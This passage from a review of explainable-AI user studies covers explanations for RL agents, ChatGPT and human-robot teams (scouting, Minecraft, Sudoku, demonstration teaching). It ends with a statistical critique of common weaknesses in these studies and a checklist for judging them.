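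The agent played a larger version of tic-tac-toe, and charts showed how it scored each square. A design team had examined the charts with GenderMag, a method for checking software from the viewpoint of imagined users. The team chose a user called "Abi", who gathers information thoroughly, avoids risk, prefers to learn step by step and is less confident with computers. These traits are more common among women. Two of the team's 13 changes stood out in participants' comments. One showed the exact chances of winning, losing and drawing when the user pointed at a square's score. The other listed the five squares that had scored highest at the agent's previous move.

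Participants had no background in AI, and each saw one version. After each game, both groups answered two questions from the after-action review, so the study tests the redesign and not the review.

| | Original (34 people) | Redesigned (35 people) | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score for understanding the agent's behavior | 109 | 129 | 0.049 (one-sided) |
| Prediction error (lower is better) | 0.113 | 0.126 | 0.089 (two-sided) |

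Hamid and colleagues conclude that the redesign improved people's understanding and may have harmed their predictions. But a two-sided test of understanding would give a p-value of about 0.098, so the evidence that the redesign improved understanding is no stronger than the evidence that it harmed predictions. The understanding score also counted every mention of a correct idea, which favored people who wrote more.

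The list of five squares may explain the worse predictions. It described the previous move, and people relied on it even when the opponent's reply had changed the situation. On one move, the correct square was not on the list, and 8 of the 35 people with the redesign predicted it, compared with 20 of the 34 without.

Women scored higher for understanding with the redesign (127.5 compared with 99.1, one-sided p = 0.015), while the rise among men was not significant. The gap between the median scores of men and women shrank from 44 points to 24. This suggests that the redesign helped women more, but a significant gain in only one group doesn't establish that without a direct comparison of the two gains.

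### Uses outside games

In *How Far Are We?*, Choudhuri, Liu and colleagues (2023) used the review to study how well ChatGPT, then running GPT-4, helped students with software engineering. They split 22 participants into a group that used only ChatGPT and a group that could use any resource except generative AI. Before each of three tasks, the ChatGPT group said whether they expected it to provide all, some or none of the information they needed. Afterward they said what it had provided, why they thought it had behaved that way, and how much they had changed its answers.

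From these reviews, the researchers identified five kinds of fault and traced them to design problems, such as not making clear what ChatGPT could and couldn't do, and making its mistakes hard to correct. The students who used ChatGPT did not perform significantly better than the others and were more frustrated. Newer models may not have these faults, but the same questions would work just as well with them.

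The adaptation leaves out the search tree, which the students would have needed to check their answers to "why". Their reports therefore describe something closer to failures than to faults in Khanna and colleagues' sense. The study also had no list of known faults to compare with the reports, so it can't show how many the students missed.

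## Explanations in human-robot teams

Someone working alongside a robot has to read its explanations while doing their own part of the job, unlike a reviewer, who can spend ten minutes on one of an agent's decisions. An explanation therefore has to save more time than it takes to read, or prevent more mistakes than reading it causes. Researchers usually measure what the person and the robot achieve together, such as how quickly they finish, which depends on the person's own skill as well as on how well they understand the robot. *Building Trust in a Human-Robot Team with Automatically Generated Explanations* (Wang, Pynadath and Hill, 2015) points out that more capable robots have often failed to make their teams more capable.

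Most of the robots in these experiments either calculated the best action from a model of the task that the researchers wrote or followed hand-written rules, rather than learning by trial and error. A program can explain such a robot's actions directly from the model or the rules. With an RL agent, researchers would first have to extract an equally accurate explanation from a neural network.

### A scouting robot with a faulty camera

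*Trust Calibration within a Human-Robot Team* (Wang, Pynadath and Hill, 2016) paired people with a simulated robot to search eight buildings in a town. The robot, which was controlled by a planner, scanned each building and reported it as safe or dangerous. The participant then decided whether to put on protective gear. Putting the gear on and taking it off each took about 30 seconds. Entering a dangerous building without it was fatal, and the team then had to search the whole town again.

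One version of the robot was always right. The other had a faulty camera that sometimes missed gunmen, so 16.7% of its reports were wrong. Some participants saw only the report. Others also saw the robot's confidence ("I am 78% confident about this assessment") or what each of its sensors had detected. The analysis covered 140 people, each of whom worked with one version of the robot for three missions:

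| Robot | Explanation | Trust (1–7) | Reports followed | Correct decisions | Successful missions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty | None | 4.31 | 74.2% | 71.9% | 52.2% |
| Faulty | Confidence | 6.15 | 84.6% | 91.9% | 97.1% |
| Faulty | Sensor readings | 6.07 | 81.5% | 87.0% | 93.7% |
| Reliable | None | 6.39 | 93.4% | 93.4% | 77.4% |
| Reliable | Confidence | 6.18 | 87.8% | 87.8% | 94.7% |
| Reliable | Sensor readings | 6.57 | 93.0% | 93.0% | 91.7% |

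With the faulty robot, both explanations significantly improved trust, decisions and mission success. With the reliable robot, neither made a significant difference to anything.

Someone who always obeyed the faulty robot would have made the correct decision 83.3% of the time. People without explanations did worse than that, because they knew the robot made mistakes but not when. The published averages allow a rough estimate of which reports people followed, assuming that the robot was wrong equally often in every group:

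| Explanation | Correct reports followed | Wrong reports followed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 78% | 57% |
| Confidence | 96% | 28% |
| Sensor readings | 91% | 34% |

(A decision is correct if the person follows a correct report or rejects a wrong one, so the share of reports followed and the share of correct decisions together determine both columns.)

By this estimate, the explanations made people rely on the robot much more selectively, as calibrated trust should. The trust ratings alone would give the opposite impression, because people rated the reliable robot 2.1 points above the faulty one without explanations, but the gap was only 0.03 with confidence levels. Wang and colleagues suggest that people trusted the faulty robot more because the explanations made it more useful. This seems right, since a robot that reports when its confidence is low is a better teammate than one with the same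 camera that doesn't.

People could make better decisions without understanding much about the robot. Those who saw only a percentage rated their understanding of the faulty robot at 5.51 out of 7, almost as high as those who saw the sensor readings (5.71). The percentage was enough to decide whether to wear the gear, but it didn't show that the camera was the problem, which someone would need to know to repair the robot. Wang and colleagues did not test what participants knew about the robot.

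### A building partner in Minecraft

In *The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming*, Paleja, Ghuy and colleagues (2022) used the same robot in two experiments, one on understanding and one on teamwork. A person and the robot had to build a house out of 89 objects in Minecraft. The robot gathered materials and crafted some of the parts, but only the person could build. The researchers wrote the robot's policy by hand as a set of small decision trees, each with two levels of yes-or-no checks.

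In the first experiment, 48 people watched recorded play with no explanation, with a short status such as "Chop Birch Wood", or with the decision tree itself. Every two minutes the screen went blank and they answered questions:

| What the questions tested | Status compared with none | Tree compared with none |
|---|---|---|
| What is happening now | No significant difference | No significant difference |
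| How the robot is deciding | Better (p < 0.05) | Better (p < 0.001) |
| What the robot will do next | No significant improvement | Better (p < 0.05) |

The tree gave viewers the best understanding. In the second experiment, 30 people with at least 20 hours of Minecraft experience built the house three times, once with each kind of explanation. The researchers told participants they were working with three different robots, although all three had the same policy. They measured how long the team took to build the house.

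Paleja and colleagues divided participants into 17 experts and 13 novices by how fast they had built the house alone. Novices finished faster with the status than with no explanation or with the tree (p < 0.05 for both), and the tree gave them no benefit. Experts were slower with explanations than without them. They were also slower when the display included the robot's guess about what the person was doing than when it showed only the robot's own policy.

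The finding about experts needs replication. Its p-value is about 0.04, and the researchers split participants into two groups after noticing two clusters in the solo building times. Their explanation is plausible, though. The robot was designed to be helpful, so an experienced player could probably guess what it would do and had little to gain from reading about it.

The tree made experts slower and did not help novices, but participants' impressions did not reflect this. Both groups rated the robot with the tree as more intelligent and a better teammate than the one without explanations, and reported no significant difference in workload.

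The tasks also differed in how much reading an explanation interfered with the work and how serious a mistake it could prevent. In the scouting missions, participants read a sentence or two before deciding, and one bad decision could undo a whole search. In Minecraft, reading the tree took time away from building, and misjudging the robot would usually lead only to some duplicated work, such as chopping wood that the robot was already fetching. A combined display overloaded Anderson and colleagues' participants even though they only had to watch.

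### Correcting a partner's picture of the task

Sometimes the person misunderstands the task rather than the robot's behavior. *Explanation-based Reward Coaching to Improve Human Performance via Reinforcement Learning* (Tabrez, Agrawal and Hayes, 2019) describes a robot that looks for such misunderstandings. It assumes that its partner acts sensibly but doesn't know about every reward or penalty. For example, if a grid has a reward of 10 in the top left corner and 100 in the top right, a partner who heads for the top left probably doesn't know about the 100.

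The robot works in three steps:

1. It calculates how someone would act if they knew about each possible combination of rewards, and finds the combination that best fits the partner's moves.
2. It simulates what the partner will do next, to see whether this leads to failure.
3. It finds the one missing piece of information that would help most, and tells the partner.

The number of combinations doubles with each reward, so three rewards give eight possible partners and ten give 1,024. The robot also needs access to the true rewards. In the experiment, the game was fully known and the robot had trained on every solution to the puzzle.

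The experiment had 26 participants, each playing a color version of Sudoku with a robot arm on a board of six by six squares. The two players filled the board from opposite sides, and colors could not repeat within a row or on neighboring squares. If a person picked up a block that would make the puzzle unsolvable, the robot interrupted. In one group it only warned that the move would lead to failure, and in the other it also named the rule that the move would eventually break. Eight of the ten games with the bare warning ended in failure, compared with two of ten when the robot also gave the reason. A standard test on these counts gives p = 0.02. Tabrez and colleagues had expected the bare warnings to make games longer and had not predicted that participants would ignore them.

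People ignored the robot's warnings because the moves looked legal. One wrote that the robot "was not giving me the reasons why the move was wrong." Two players failed even when the robot gave a reason. One was too absorbed in the game to take in what the robot said, and the other had begun to treat the robot as a competitor.

The robot was always right in this game, so anything that made people obey it improved the result. A study with a robot that was sometimes wrong would show whether people judge the reason it gives or are just more easily persuaded by a warning that includes one. *Autonomous Justification for Enabling Explainable Decision Support in Human-Robot Teaming* (Luebbers, Tabrez and colleagues, 2023) proposes that robots justify only distinctly important decisions, which would also mean fewer interruptions.

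### Arrows and heat maps

The same laboratory tested guidance that people see instead of hear. University of Colorado Boulder's *PhD students explore trust between humans and robots augmented reality version* (2022) describes a life-size game of Minesweeper in which a person wearing an augmented-reality headset searches for hidden mines with a drone. Luebbers and Hayes (2024) give search and rescue as an intended application. The university describes the drone's algorithm as based on reinforcement learning, but the algorithm is closer to a planner because it recalculates the best moves each turn from a known model of the game.

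*Comparing levels and types of situational awareness* (Daronnat, Azzopardi and Halvey, 2022) distinguishes prescriptive support, which guides a person toward a particular choice, from descriptive support, which gives the person information for their own decision. The 19 participants played a game with prescriptive arrows showing where to go, with a descriptive heat map showing how likely each square was to hide a mine, and with both.

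The drone's sensor shows why the difference matters. The board had 45 squares and four mines. The sensor missed 1% of mines and gave a false alarm on 10% of empty squares. If every square is equally likely to hide a mine at the start, the chance that a square has one after a single alarm is

(4/45 × 0.99) / (4/45 × 0.99 + 41/45 × 0.10) = 0.49

About half of the first alarms are false, and the arrows often change direction as the drone collects more readings. Without the heat map, players can't see why the arrows change. When participants ranked the three kinds of guidance for trust, with 3 as the best, the heat map and arrows together averaged 2.52, the heat map alone 2.16 and the arrows alone 1.32. But participants always used the combination last, after practicing with each part, and a higher rank for trust doesn't show that anyone found the mines faster.

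### Whether understanding improved the teamwork

Explanations improved team results in some of these experiments, but none shows that they did so by improving people's understanding of the robot. That would require a study to measure understanding and team results in the same people. Wang and colleagues come closest, with a correlation of 0.175 between self-rated understanding and mission success, which accounts for about 3% of the variation in success. Paleja and colleagues tested understanding in a separate group because stopping to question people would have disrupted the building. The novices who gained nothing from the tree may have understood it but lost time reading it, or they may never have read it. Asking a few questions after each house would help distinguish these possibilities.

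An explanation can also give people a hint about the task, as the saliency maps did for chess players. The Sudoku player learns which rule is involved, and the scout who hears "78% confident" learns how dangerous the building is. Researchers could separate the two effects by giving a control group the same information from another source, such as a danger gauge on the screen.

For agents trained by RL, the best evidence comes from the study of distal explanations discussed earlier, in which knowing the agent's later action helped people choose how to assist it. But participants only answered questions about what to do and didn't play under time pressure, so their scores don't account for the time it takes to read the explanations.

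### Teaching a policy by demonstration

Teams can avoid that drawback by learning about the robot before the work starts, for example from demonstrations chosen to reveal its priorities. Suppose a delivery robot loses 1 point for every step and an unknown number of extra points for driving through mud. If it takes two extra steps to avoid one muddy square, the mud penalty must be more than 2. If it drives through the mud when the detour would take four extra steps, the penalty must be less than 4. Each demonstration rules out some possible penalties, and a good teaching program picks demonstrations that rule out the incorrect values learners are likely to believe.

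Narayan (2025), in *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples*, tested adding two classroom teaching techniques to robot demonstrations and practice tests. All 39 participants watched demonstrations of two simple robots, each following the best policy for a small grid, and took practice tests with feedback. The control group only predicted the robot's path. A second group also explained their predictions. A third group saw a wrong path, explained the mistake and then gave the correct path. Narayan took the wrong paths from the most common errors in an earlier study.

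The groups did not differ significantly in how many paths they predicted correctly, either immediately (p = 0.528) or a day or so later (p = 0.873), and the results supported none of Narayan's six hypotheses. Narayan nevertheless concludes that the additions improve retention, because both groups that received them got slightly better between the two tests while the control group got slightly worse. That difference was not significant either (p = 0.590). Only 8 of the 13 people who had explained their predictions returned for the second test, compared with 12 of the 14 in the control group, so the more motivated learners may have been overrepresented. Narayan estimates that a proper test would need 20 to 40 people per group.

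Of the 25 people who gave written explanations, 15 reasoned mainly about costs and rewards, and only two mainly copied earlier demonstrations. In Lage and colleagues' HIV task, by contrast, most people looked for similar cases. The grids may have encouraged reasoning about costs because they had few features and the lessons focused on the trade-offs between them. The 15 also predicted better than most of the others, but they may have been better at such puzzles anyway, so this doesn't show that teaching people to reason that way would help.

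### Telling people what the robot has not learned

An explanation can also help the person teach the robot. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) studies robots that use inverse reinforcement learning to infer people's preferences from their demonstrations. For example, a person teaching a robot arm to carry a mug across a table might keep the mug upright every time but vary its distance from a laptop. The robot can't tell whether the person doesn't care about the laptop or was too busy with the mug to think about it.

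Merker and colleagues' method treats large variation as a sign that the demonstrations may not have covered a feature properly. The robot then names that feature ("I am uncertain about how to handle distance to the laptop") and asks for more demonstrations. It weights the named feature heavily and the others lightly when learning from the new demonstrations, and does the reverse for the original ones.

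In the user study, 12 people guided a real robot arm by hand. Each of them gave demonstrations after no guidance, after watching the robot carry out what it had learned so far, and after hearing which feature it was unsure about. The researchers measured how much the new demonstrations improved the learned reward, on a scale where 1 is the full range between the worst and best movements in the test set:

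| What people received | Change in performance |
|---|---|
| No guidance | −0.018 |
| A view of the robot's current behavior | −0.016 |
| An explanation naming the feature | +0.021 |
| The same explanation, without the special weighting | −0.017 |

The explanation was significantly better than either alternative (p < 0.001), but almost all of the gain came from the weighting (last row). When the researchers applied the weighting in all three conditions, the differences were no longer significant. The explanation still matters because the robot can reasonably assume that the person was attending to a feature only after naming it. After the explanation, most people reported concentrating on the named feature, and they became less consistent about the others. When they watched the robot instead, they often misidentified what it had failed to learn.

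The explanations did not significantly reduce workload. Five people preferred hearing the explanation, five preferred watching the robot, and two preferred no guidance. Some found it easier to correct a path they had seen than to act on a verbal explanation. *How Can Everyday Users Efficiently Teach Robots by Demonstrations?* (2023) instead used an augmented-reality display to direct 24 novices to the parts of the workspace where the robot was most uncertain.

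In Merker and colleagues' user study, the explanation always named the right feature. A robot in use would have to infer that feature from the variation, as it did in their simulations. If it guessed wrong, it would direct the person's attention to the wrong feature and also give the new demonstrations the wrong weights.

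## Reading the results: common weaknesses and how to detect them

Most methods for explaining RL agents have never been tested on people. According to Towers and colleagues, a 2024 survey by Milani and colleagues found user studies in only 16 of 74 papers (22%). Saulières, whose search went up to 2024, found them in 55 of 238 papers (23%). The two counts overlap because Saulières included the papers that Milani and colleagues had surveyed.

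Peters and Carman (2023), in *Unjustified Sample Sizes and Generalizations in Explainable AI Research*, reviewed 220 user studies of AI explanations published from 2012 to 2022. In 194 of them (88%), the researchers gave no reason for the number of participants, although Peters and Carman would have accepted even a rule of thumb or a limited budget.

### When "no significant difference" becomes "no difference"

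In the study of saliency maps by Huber and colleagues, people who watched well-chosen clips scored 2.50 for picking important objects without maps and 2.55 with them. It is tempting to conclude that the maps did nothing, but a confidence interval shows how large an effect the study could have missed. The published 95% intervals are 1.89 to 3.03 without maps and 2.02 to 3.06 with them. Dividing half the width of each by 1.96 gives standard errors of about 0.29 and 0.27. The standard error of the difference is then

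√(0.29² + 0.27²) = 0.40

and the 95% interval for the difference is 0.05 ± 0.78, or about −0.7 to 0.8. Choosing the clips well raised the score by 1.0. So the maps could have been useless, harmful or almost as helpful as the choice of clips.

To show that maps make no worthwhile difference, researchers would have to choose the smallest difference that matters, say 0.5 points, and find that the whole interval lies between −0.5 and 0.5. This would take about 2.4 times as many people, even if the observed difference were exactly zero.

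A small effect can also be mistaken for a non-significant one. Towers and colleagues found a correlation of 0.325 between the total time people took and their accuracy. They called this weak and concluded that slower people were not significantly more accurate. But with 100 participants, a correlation of that size has a p-value of about 0.001.

Peters and Carman make a similar mistake. They expected well-supported broad conclusions to come from larger samples, and they treated the lack of a significant correlation (0.168, p = 0.061) as a sign that many such conclusions lacked support. But the 95% interval ran from −0.01 to 0.34, and the correlation became significant when they excluded papers that had not been peer-reviewed (p = 0.027).

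### One-sided tests that point the other way

In a one-sided test, a p-value near 1 means the difference went in the opposite direction from the one predicted. To judge how strong the evidence is for this reversed difference, a reader can subtract the p-value from 1 and double the result, which gives an approximate two-sided p-value.

Three results from the *GANterfactual-RL* study by Huber and colleagues show why this matters:

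| Prediction | What happened | One-sided p | Two-sided p | How the paper describes it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People understand less with the older images than with none | They scored higher (1.18 compared with 0.80) | 0.953 | 0.09 | The images "resulted in a better understanding" |
| People are more satisfied with the newer images than with none, after the understanding task | They were less satisfied | 0.996 | 0.008 | They "were not more satisfied" |
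| The same, after choosing between agents | They were less satisfied | 0.967 | 0.07 | They "were not more satisfied" |

Huber and colleagues treat the weakest of these three results as a real effect, but describe the strongest, which counts against their own method, only as a lack of improvement. A two-sided test would have applied the same standard to all three.

### Near misses and many tests

Some researchers call a p-value between 0.05 and 0.10 "marginally significant". Huber and colleagues used the term in their saliency study for the two possible benefits of the maps described earlier, but in the discussion they write without this qualification that the maps "improved participants' ability to place appropriate trust". Readers can catch this by checking the claims in a paper's discussion against the p-values in its results.

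Researchers also tend to use the term only for results they hoped for. The evidence that adding maps to random clips did harm is stronger than the evidence for either benefit.

Testing many outcomes makes false positives more likely. The *GANterfactual-RL* study reports 12 tests and no correction for their number. If the explanations had no effect at all, 12 independent tests at the 0.05 level would produce at least one significant result 46% of the time. The Holm correction reduces this risk. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the smallest with 0.05/12, the next with 0.05/11 and so on. Once a p-value exceeds its threshold, it and all larger p-values count as non-significant.

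| Comparison | p-value | Threshold | Significant after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding: newer images or none | 0.001 | 0.0042 | Yes |
| Satisfaction after the understanding task: none or older images | 0.004 | 0.0045 | Yes |
| Satisfaction after choosing between agents: none or older images | 0.008 | 0.0050 | No |
| Understanding: newer or older images | 0.038 | 0.0056 | No |

Correcting for all 12 tests may be too strict, because satisfaction is a separate question from understanding. But even if the correction covers only the three tests of understanding, the advantage of the newer images over the older ones is not significant at its threshold of 0.025. Preregistration doesn't solve this problem, because each of the 12 planned tests can still produce a false positive. Naming one main comparison in advance would help more.

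Correcting for multiple tests can also make a study look weaker than it is. Of the 17 tests listed in the saliency study, five are significant before correction and one after. All five are among the eight tests that compare well-chosen clips with random ones, and chance alone would usually produce at most one significant result in eight tests. The conclusion that the choice of clips matters is therefore better supported than most of the individual results.

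### Several answers from one person

Four answers from one person are less informative than one answer from each of four people. This is why the original causal chains seemed to help in one analysis of the distal explanations study but not in the other.

Towers and colleagues collected 400 answers about each explanation from 100 people. Their published counts imply that, with the training videos, 9 people got no answers right, 24 got one, 23 got two, 33 got three and 11 got all four. If the answers were independent, the variance of these scores would be about 4 × 0.53 × 0.47 = 1.00, but it is 1.35. For m answers per person with a correlation of ρ between them, the variance grows by a factor of

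1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is 4, so ρ is about 0.12, and the 400 answers are worth roughly 300 independent ones (400 / 1.35). The margin of error on the 53% accuracy rises only slightly, from 4.9 to 5.7 percentage points. But with 16 answers per person and the same correlation, 1,600 answers would be worth only about 570 independent ones.

Treating each person's responses as independent is probably a greater problem for answering times, since a slow reader is slow on every question. Towers and colleagues' one significant difference in answering times (p = 0.029) comes from a test that treats all 400 times as independent. Researchers can avoid the problem by analyzing one score per person or using a statistical model that accounts for differences between people.

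### Groups that lose different numbers of people

In the *GANterfactual-RL* study, Huber and colleagues excluded nobody from the control group, two people from the group with the older images and seven from the group with the newer ones, partly under a rule that the control group could not break. A reader can estimate how much this matters by putting the missing people back and giving them the score of someone guessing, which is 0.6 out of 3:

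| | No images | Older images | Newer images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published mean | 0.80 | 1.18 | 1.65 |
| Mean with the missing people as guessers | 0.80 | 1.14 | 1.41 |

The newer images' advantage falls from 0.85 to 0.61 over no images and from 0.47 to 0.27 over the older images. The advantage over no images is still large and remains statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. It is doubtful whether the advantage over the older images is large or remains significant after the correction.

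The saliency study by Huber and colleagues had a fairer exclusion rule, because people in any of the four groups could fail it. They counted how often each person paused a video or watched it to the end, and excluded people whose count was lower than the number of videos in the task. This removed 5 people from one task and 11 from the other. Whatever rule they use, researchers should also report the results with everyone included.

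### Percentages from different tasks

Huber and colleagues compare their counterfactual images with saliency maps and reward bars by the share of the maximum score that people reached in each study. (They give 50% for their own images, but their published mean of 1.65 out of 3 is 55%.)

These percentages ignore what a guesser would score. In the saliency study, a guesser scores −1 out of 2 for the power-pill agent, or −50%, because wrong choices cost points. The next table assumes that the other agents in that study were similar. With the reward bars, people chose among three answers, so guessing gives 33%. The last column shows how far people got from guessing toward a perfect score:

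| Explanation | Share of maximum | Guessing | Progress from guessing to maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency maps | 37% | −50% | 58% |
| Counterfactual images | 55% | 20% | 44% |
| Reward bars | 60% | 33% | 40% |

The order is now reversed, but this doesn't mean saliency maps are the best explanation. The tasks still differed in difficulty, and people who saw the same clips without maps did about as well. To compare explanations, researchers have to test them on the same task, with the same agents and a shared control group.

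### Small games, crowdworkers and weak agents

Researchers often generalize from their participants to people as a whole. Peters and Carman found at least one such conclusion in 150 of the 220 papers they reviewed. Of the 152 studies that tested only lay users, 107 showed no sign that the researchers had asked about technical background, although this background affects how people respond to explanations. Peters and Carman recommend writing "participants preferred" instead of "people prefer".

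More careful wording is not always enough. In *ReShap* (2026), Qian and colleagues conclude that their method performs well in complex environments "while preserving human comprehensibility and trust". They acknowledge that their user study was narrow, as it covered one decision tree for one game. "Preserving" also implies a comparison with the original agent, but they report trust ratings only for the tree.

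Results from one game may not hold in another. In Septon and colleagues' study, for example, among people who saw no reward bars, HIGHLIGHTS helped in Pacman but not in the driving simulator. Towers and colleagues argue that overconfidence is a systematic problem because three studies found it across different environments, but all three used Pacman, and only one also used a second environment.

Crowdworkers may also respond to an explanation differently from the developers it is meant for. In the saliency study, the few participants with a background in AI seemed to benefit more from the maps than the others. This is a reason to test developers, but the group was too small to support conclusions about them. Towers and colleagues concluded that no personal characteristic predicted accuracy, but age, gender, education and prior knowledge together accounted for 22% of the variation. These characteristics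 may have influenced accuracy, or the model may have fit noise in a small sample.

Weak agents can distort results in either direction. If an agent blunders, a good explanation of its goal may seem wrong. If its behavior is trivial, as when Qian and colleagues' agent repeated a single action, almost any explanation will succeed. Towers and colleagues suggest training agents for 200 million steps instead of 10 million.

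The usual defense of these studies is that researchers need simple settings to keep control. They need a known right answer, several comparable agents and enough participants, which are hard to get in a hospital or on a road. Huber and colleagues chose Pacman because agents can develop different strategies in it and anyone can learn the rules quickly. Saulières describes an established division between tests with experts on the real task, tests with lay people, and measurements that involve no people, and each is useful.

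This defense is convincing for studies that use a small game to test whether one explanation helps more than another and why, but such studies are a poor basis for estimating how much an explanation would help a clinician. An explanation that fails to help in Pacman may still help elsewhere, because a video of Pacman already shows nearly everything that matters and leaves the explanation little to add. Researchers could find out how far a result extends by repeating the test with one change at a time, such as a second game, a stronger agent or a group of developers.

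### A checklist for judging a study

The first five questions matter most, because no analysis can rescue a study that measured the wrong thing or made an unfair comparison.

1. What did participants have to do, and does the conclusion claim more than that?
2. What would someone score by guessing, or by knowing the game but not the agent?
3. Did the control group see the same situations for the same length of time, without the explanation?
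4. Could participants read the answer directly off the explanation?
5. Did anyone check that the explanation was accurate about the agent?
6. Why did the researchers choose this number of participants, and could people in every group fail the exclusion rules?
7. Where the researchers report no difference, how large a difference does the confidence interval allow?
8. Which comparison did they name in advance as the main one, how many others did they test, and in which direction?
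9. Does the analysis allow for several answers coming from the same person?
10. Which users, agents and tasks does the conclusion cover, and which of them did the researchers test?
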